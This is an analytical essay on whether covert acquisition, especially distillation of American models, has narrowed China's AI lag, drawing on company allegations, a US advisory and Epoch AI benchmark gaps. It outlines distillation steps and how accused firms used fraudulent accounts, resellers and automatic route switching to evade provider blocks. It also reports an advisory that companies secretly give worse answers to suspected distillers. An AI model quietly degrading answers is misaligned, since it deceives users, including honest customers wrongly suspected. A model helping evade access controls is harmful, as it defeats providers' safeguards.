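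A thief can copy the code used to train a model, but engineers also learn from experience which data to leave out and how to tell when a long training run is going wrong. This skill is probably easier to re-create than a bomb designer's, because researchers publish much of the field's basic knowledge and can run small experiments every day. A state that steals the code still needs chips, somewhat as the Soviets still needed plutonium.

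AI also differs from all the Cold War cases because a stolen model could teach the thief some of the missing skill. A capable model can explain an error in training code and suggest a fix, whereas engineers working from Fuchs's plan could not ask it why a casting had cracked. This would help most if the stolen model were clearly better than any the thief could already use.

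## Whether espionage has sped up rival states' AI

Economists could estimate how much East Germany gained from spying because the Stasi's records survived. The equivalent question for Chinese AI is how far behind the United States it would be if nobody in China had acquired anything covertly, but outsiders have no such records.

In mid-2026 the best Chinese models were a few months behind the best American ones. They would probably be further behind without distillation (training on another model's outputs), but nobody has published a measurement of how much further. No public evidence shows that any Chinese model's abilities came from stolen weights or from files taken by an insider.

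| Explanation for China's progress | Evidence that would single it out | Covert? |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic talent | Chinese teams invent methods that foreign developers later adopt | No |
| Published research | Chinese developers use foreign methods only after they appear in papers | No |
| Open models | Chinese developers start from weights that someone else released | No |
| Foreign chips | Developers with more chips do better, whatever data they use | Only if smuggled |
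| Distillation | A model trained without American outputs does worse than an otherwise identical one trained with them | Usually, if it relies on false accounts |
| Theft | An unpublished American method or secret weights turn up in a Chinese model | Yes |

Chinese laboratories can learn from published work without espionage. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many of them initially built on Llama, a model whose weights Meta had released. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) notes that most of the leading laboratories publish details of their models, so they also learn from each other. Limited chips and money hold them back. Kyle Chan told a House committee that Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone.

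### How distillation works

AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The process is much the same when the stronger model belongs to a rival:

1. The developer writes thousands of prompts that exercise a particular skill, such as repairing faulty code.
2. The stronger model, called the teacher, answers them, ideally showing its reasoning.
3. People or software throw out the bad answers.
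4. The developer trains its own model, the student, to give answers like the ones that remain.

Training a model on another model's answers may require few examples. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used those to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

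A teacher model can also grade a student model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A student model can learn from such grades by trial and error, without seeing Claude's own answers.

Someone who steals a model's weights has the whole model, including abilities nobody has thought to test, while a distiller gets only an imitation of the skills it asked about. The distiller also needs a capable model of its own, chips to train it, and staff who know what to ask. But it does not have to break in, and it can return whenever a better model becomes available. Anthropic says that when it released a new model, the Chinese company MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic could see this because every request passed through its systems.

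### What American companies and officials allege

In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

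Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses and request data. It says the request data led to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic is well placed to count its own traffic, but outsiders cannot check its records. It also competes with these companies and campaigns to limit their access to chips.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of the benefit. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges, but that was still about 14 times the number of examples in the Shanghai project.

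OpenAI told a House committee the same month that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", according to Defense One (2026). On 23 April, the White House released a memorandum from Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Its central charge, quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, was that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Kratsios promised to share information with American AI companies but did not name any Chinese ones. He also said the copies did not match the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

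The most detailed government accusation is advisory AA26-251A, which the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September 2026. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted "billions of tokens" (words or parts of words) over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, used grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations", and switched routes automatically when an American company blocked one.

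The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The scale shows that the companies valued the outputs, but not how much worse their models would have been without them. Just Security's contributor, who wants sanctions on the companies, wrote that spring that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory. The advisory adds a great deal about methods and targets, but no comparison that would show how much the companies' models depended on distillation.

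Some of its dates are also a problem. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. DeepSeek released the original R1 on 20 January 2025, but at least eight of the 12 came out after that, according to the release dates in Epoch AI's table of model scores. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in late September 2025, after the stated period ended. These later models could have helped DeepSeek improve subsequent versions, but not the original R1 that startled investors that January. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download and build on.

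### Whether it is theft or espionage

Distillation is not in itself illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models, so a Chinese company that ignores those terms may be breaching its contract. It is harder to call distillation theft of trade secrets, because lawful customers are allowed to reverse-engineer a product and the developer itself sends them the answers. Prosecutors would have a better argument if a distiller used false accounts to extract reasoning that the developer hides. Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese university centre, calls the legal status of distillation "ambiguous", which seems fair.

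In July 2026, China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but defended distillation as a technique that developers in both countries widely used, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The denial is hard to believe, because Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models in an April 2025 paper.

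The ministry has a better argument in defence of distillation. After the September advisory, it called distillation a "neutral technical means" and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, confirms that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models. But the Chinese developers released those models for others to use, whereas Anthropic tries to stop Chinese companies from using its models.

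Johnson (2026) points out in *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* that American AI companies also face lawsuits from writers, artists and publishers who accuse them of training on copyrighted work without permission. The lawsuits make the companies' complaint about distillation look inconsistent, but they don't justify using false accounts.

Most of the alleged distillation does not count as state espionage. The agencies say only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". In the documents that Reuters reviewed, Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper, but does not tell companies to distil American models. This evidence supports "stood to benefit" among the four degrees of state involvement. The Washington Examiner's headline called the distillation "espionage", and its article described foreigners "cracking into" American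 networks, but distillers do not need to break into networks.

A Chinese army laboratory that secretly distilled an American model would be committing state espionage. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that the Chinese military and police already use models built partly through distillation, but this does not show who ordered the distillation.

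### How large the gap is

The research group Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into one capability index and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. This estimate appears to cover models up to December 2025.

The index also gives a way to turn points into time. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. If the best Chinese model is 7 points behind, then:

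$$\frac{7\text{ points}}{14\text{ points per year}} = 0.5\text{ years} = 6\text{ months}$$

Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 when it came out on 16 July 2026, while the leading American model at the time, Claude Fable 5, had 162.5. The gap of about 5 points is equivalent to 4.4 months.

Another way to measure the lag is by the age of the American model that K3 just failed to match. That model, GPT-5.4 Pro, was released on 5 March, which again gives 4.4 months. The two methods do not always agree so well. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 open-weight models, many of the best of which are Chinese, had trailed closed ones by four months on average, and by 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be almost seven months, but the best score was rising faster than usual that spring, so each month was worth more points. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*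 that results also depend on whether a model is compared with the next one above it, the next one below it, or a line through them all.

The scores are uncertain by 2 or 3 points in either direction, which is a lot when the gap is 5 points. Developers in both countries have released stronger models since July.

Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 percent, citing Stanford's AI Index. This need not contradict Epoch AI's estimate, because a small gap in scores can represent months of progress. K3 scored only about 3 percent below Fable 5, but the whole field had taken more than four months to improve by that much.

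### What it takes to credit months to theft

Suppose the gap is 7 points, or six months, and an official says that it would have been 14 points, or a year, without covert acquisition. The official is crediting covert acquisition with six months. That requires several assumptions:

- The Chinese model would have scored 7 points lower without American outputs. Measuring this properly would mean training the same model twice, once with them and once without.
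- The developer would not have replaced the missing data. In practice it might have hired experts to write examples or distilled an open model.
- The index reflects general ability. Distillers concentrate on coding and other skills that benchmarks test, so their scores may rise more than their models' usefulness.
- The data came through false accounts or other covert means, and not from answers that users had posted publicly.

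Even a perfect experiment would not give each cause a unique share of a model's improvement. Suppose that distilled data alone would add 2 points to a model's score and smuggled chips alone would add 1, but both together would add 5 because the chips let the developer use more of the data. Removing the data would then lower the score by 4 points, while removing only the chips would lower it by 3. An official worried about distillation could truthfully credit it with 4 of the 5 points, and one worried about smuggling could truthfully credit smuggling with 3, even though those credits add up to 7.

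In the dispute over K3, the US government accused Moonshot of both distilling Anthropic's model and using banned Nvidia chips, according to OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). Anthropic says that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips.

### How much difference distillation made

American officials tend to think the effect is large. One told Reuters in November 2026 that Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and the Reuters report gives no measurement from either side.

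K3 is the best example for the officials' case. Moonshot's previous model in Epoch AI's table, Kimi K2.7 Code, scored 150.5 on 12 June. K3 scored nearly 7 points more 34 days later, a rise that normally takes the leading developers about six months. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5, released on 9 June, to train K3.

But five weeks is very little time to train a model as large as K3, and Moonshot had probably begun its main training before Fable 5 existed. Data from Fable 5 could still have improved the last stage of training, where a few good examples help most. K3's size and Moonshot's chips could explain much of the rest of the improvement, and K2.7 Code may have been a poor baseline because it was a specialised coding model.

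The companies' effort to get the data is a better argument for a large effect. MiniMax probably would not have paid for 13 million exchanges, and switched to a new model within a day, if the answers had been little use. Developers with fewer chips also gain more from a shortcut that spares them failed experiments.

One argument for a small effect is that Chinese models had cut much of their lag, measured in months, before most of the models on the agencies' DeepSeek list came out. In June 2024 no Chinese model in Epoch AI's table had matched GPT-4, which was 15 months old. By January 2025 R1 had outscored o1-mini, which was four months old, and was 3 points behind the leading American model. K3, released after at least a year and a half of alleged distillation, was no closer to the lead than R1 had been.

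DeepSeek also published a good account of its methods. Its paper on R1 describes an earlier version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, by attempting problems whose answers a program could check. That method does not require another model to learn from, but the paper does not rule one out, because the underlying model was trained on web text that included other models' answers.

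DeepSeek had the staff to do such work. The Hoover Institution found that more than half of the company's researchers had careers only in China, but that figure covers only the 271 of 356 authors whose affiliations are known. Depending on the other 85, the share could be anywhere from 41 to 65 percent. Eighty researchers had worked or studied at American institutions, and they were the most cited group, so lawful training abroad mattered too. The study shows that DeepSeek could have developed its models without covert help, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek did so.

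Officials can reasonably reply to the argument from R1 that Chinese developers might have fallen much further behind without distillation. The best American score rose by about 20 points between R1's release and K3's, so Chinese developers had to improve almost as fast just to keep the gap from growing much.

The companies that made the most use of distillation probably saved some months of work on coding and on agents that carry out tasks for users. Published evidence does not show that distillation is the main reason for China's progress. The case that spies made a difference is much weaker. Linwei Ding's files are not known to have helped train any model, and the clearest gains from theft are in memory chips, which could help Chinese AI later.

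American defences may soon help test whether espionage has sped up Chinese AI. US agencies advised AI companies to secretly give slightly worse answers to customers they suspect of distilling their models. This would also harm honest customers who were wrongly suspected, an objection raised in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. If the defences work and Chinese models then fall further behind, the case that espionage had a large effect will be much stronger. But Washington announced tighter chip restrictions in November 2026, so it may be hard to tell which measure caused the slowdown.
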